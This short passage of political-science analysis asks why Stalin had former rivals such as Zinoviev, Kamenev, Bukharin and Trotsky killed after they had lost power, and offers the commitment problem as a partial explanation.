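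Stalin came closer to being certain of winning after 1930, when his old rivals had lost their offices and could no longer challenge him. He still had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot in 1936 and Bukharin and Rykov in 1938. Tomsky killed himself before he could be arrested, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico in 1940. The bargaining models suggest Stalin had little to gain by killing people who had already given up nearly everything. But the commitment problem may have given him a reason, since no promise of loyalty could bind them if his position weakened. Fear of old rivals cannot have been his only motive, because his purges also killed many thousands of people who had never competed with him for power.
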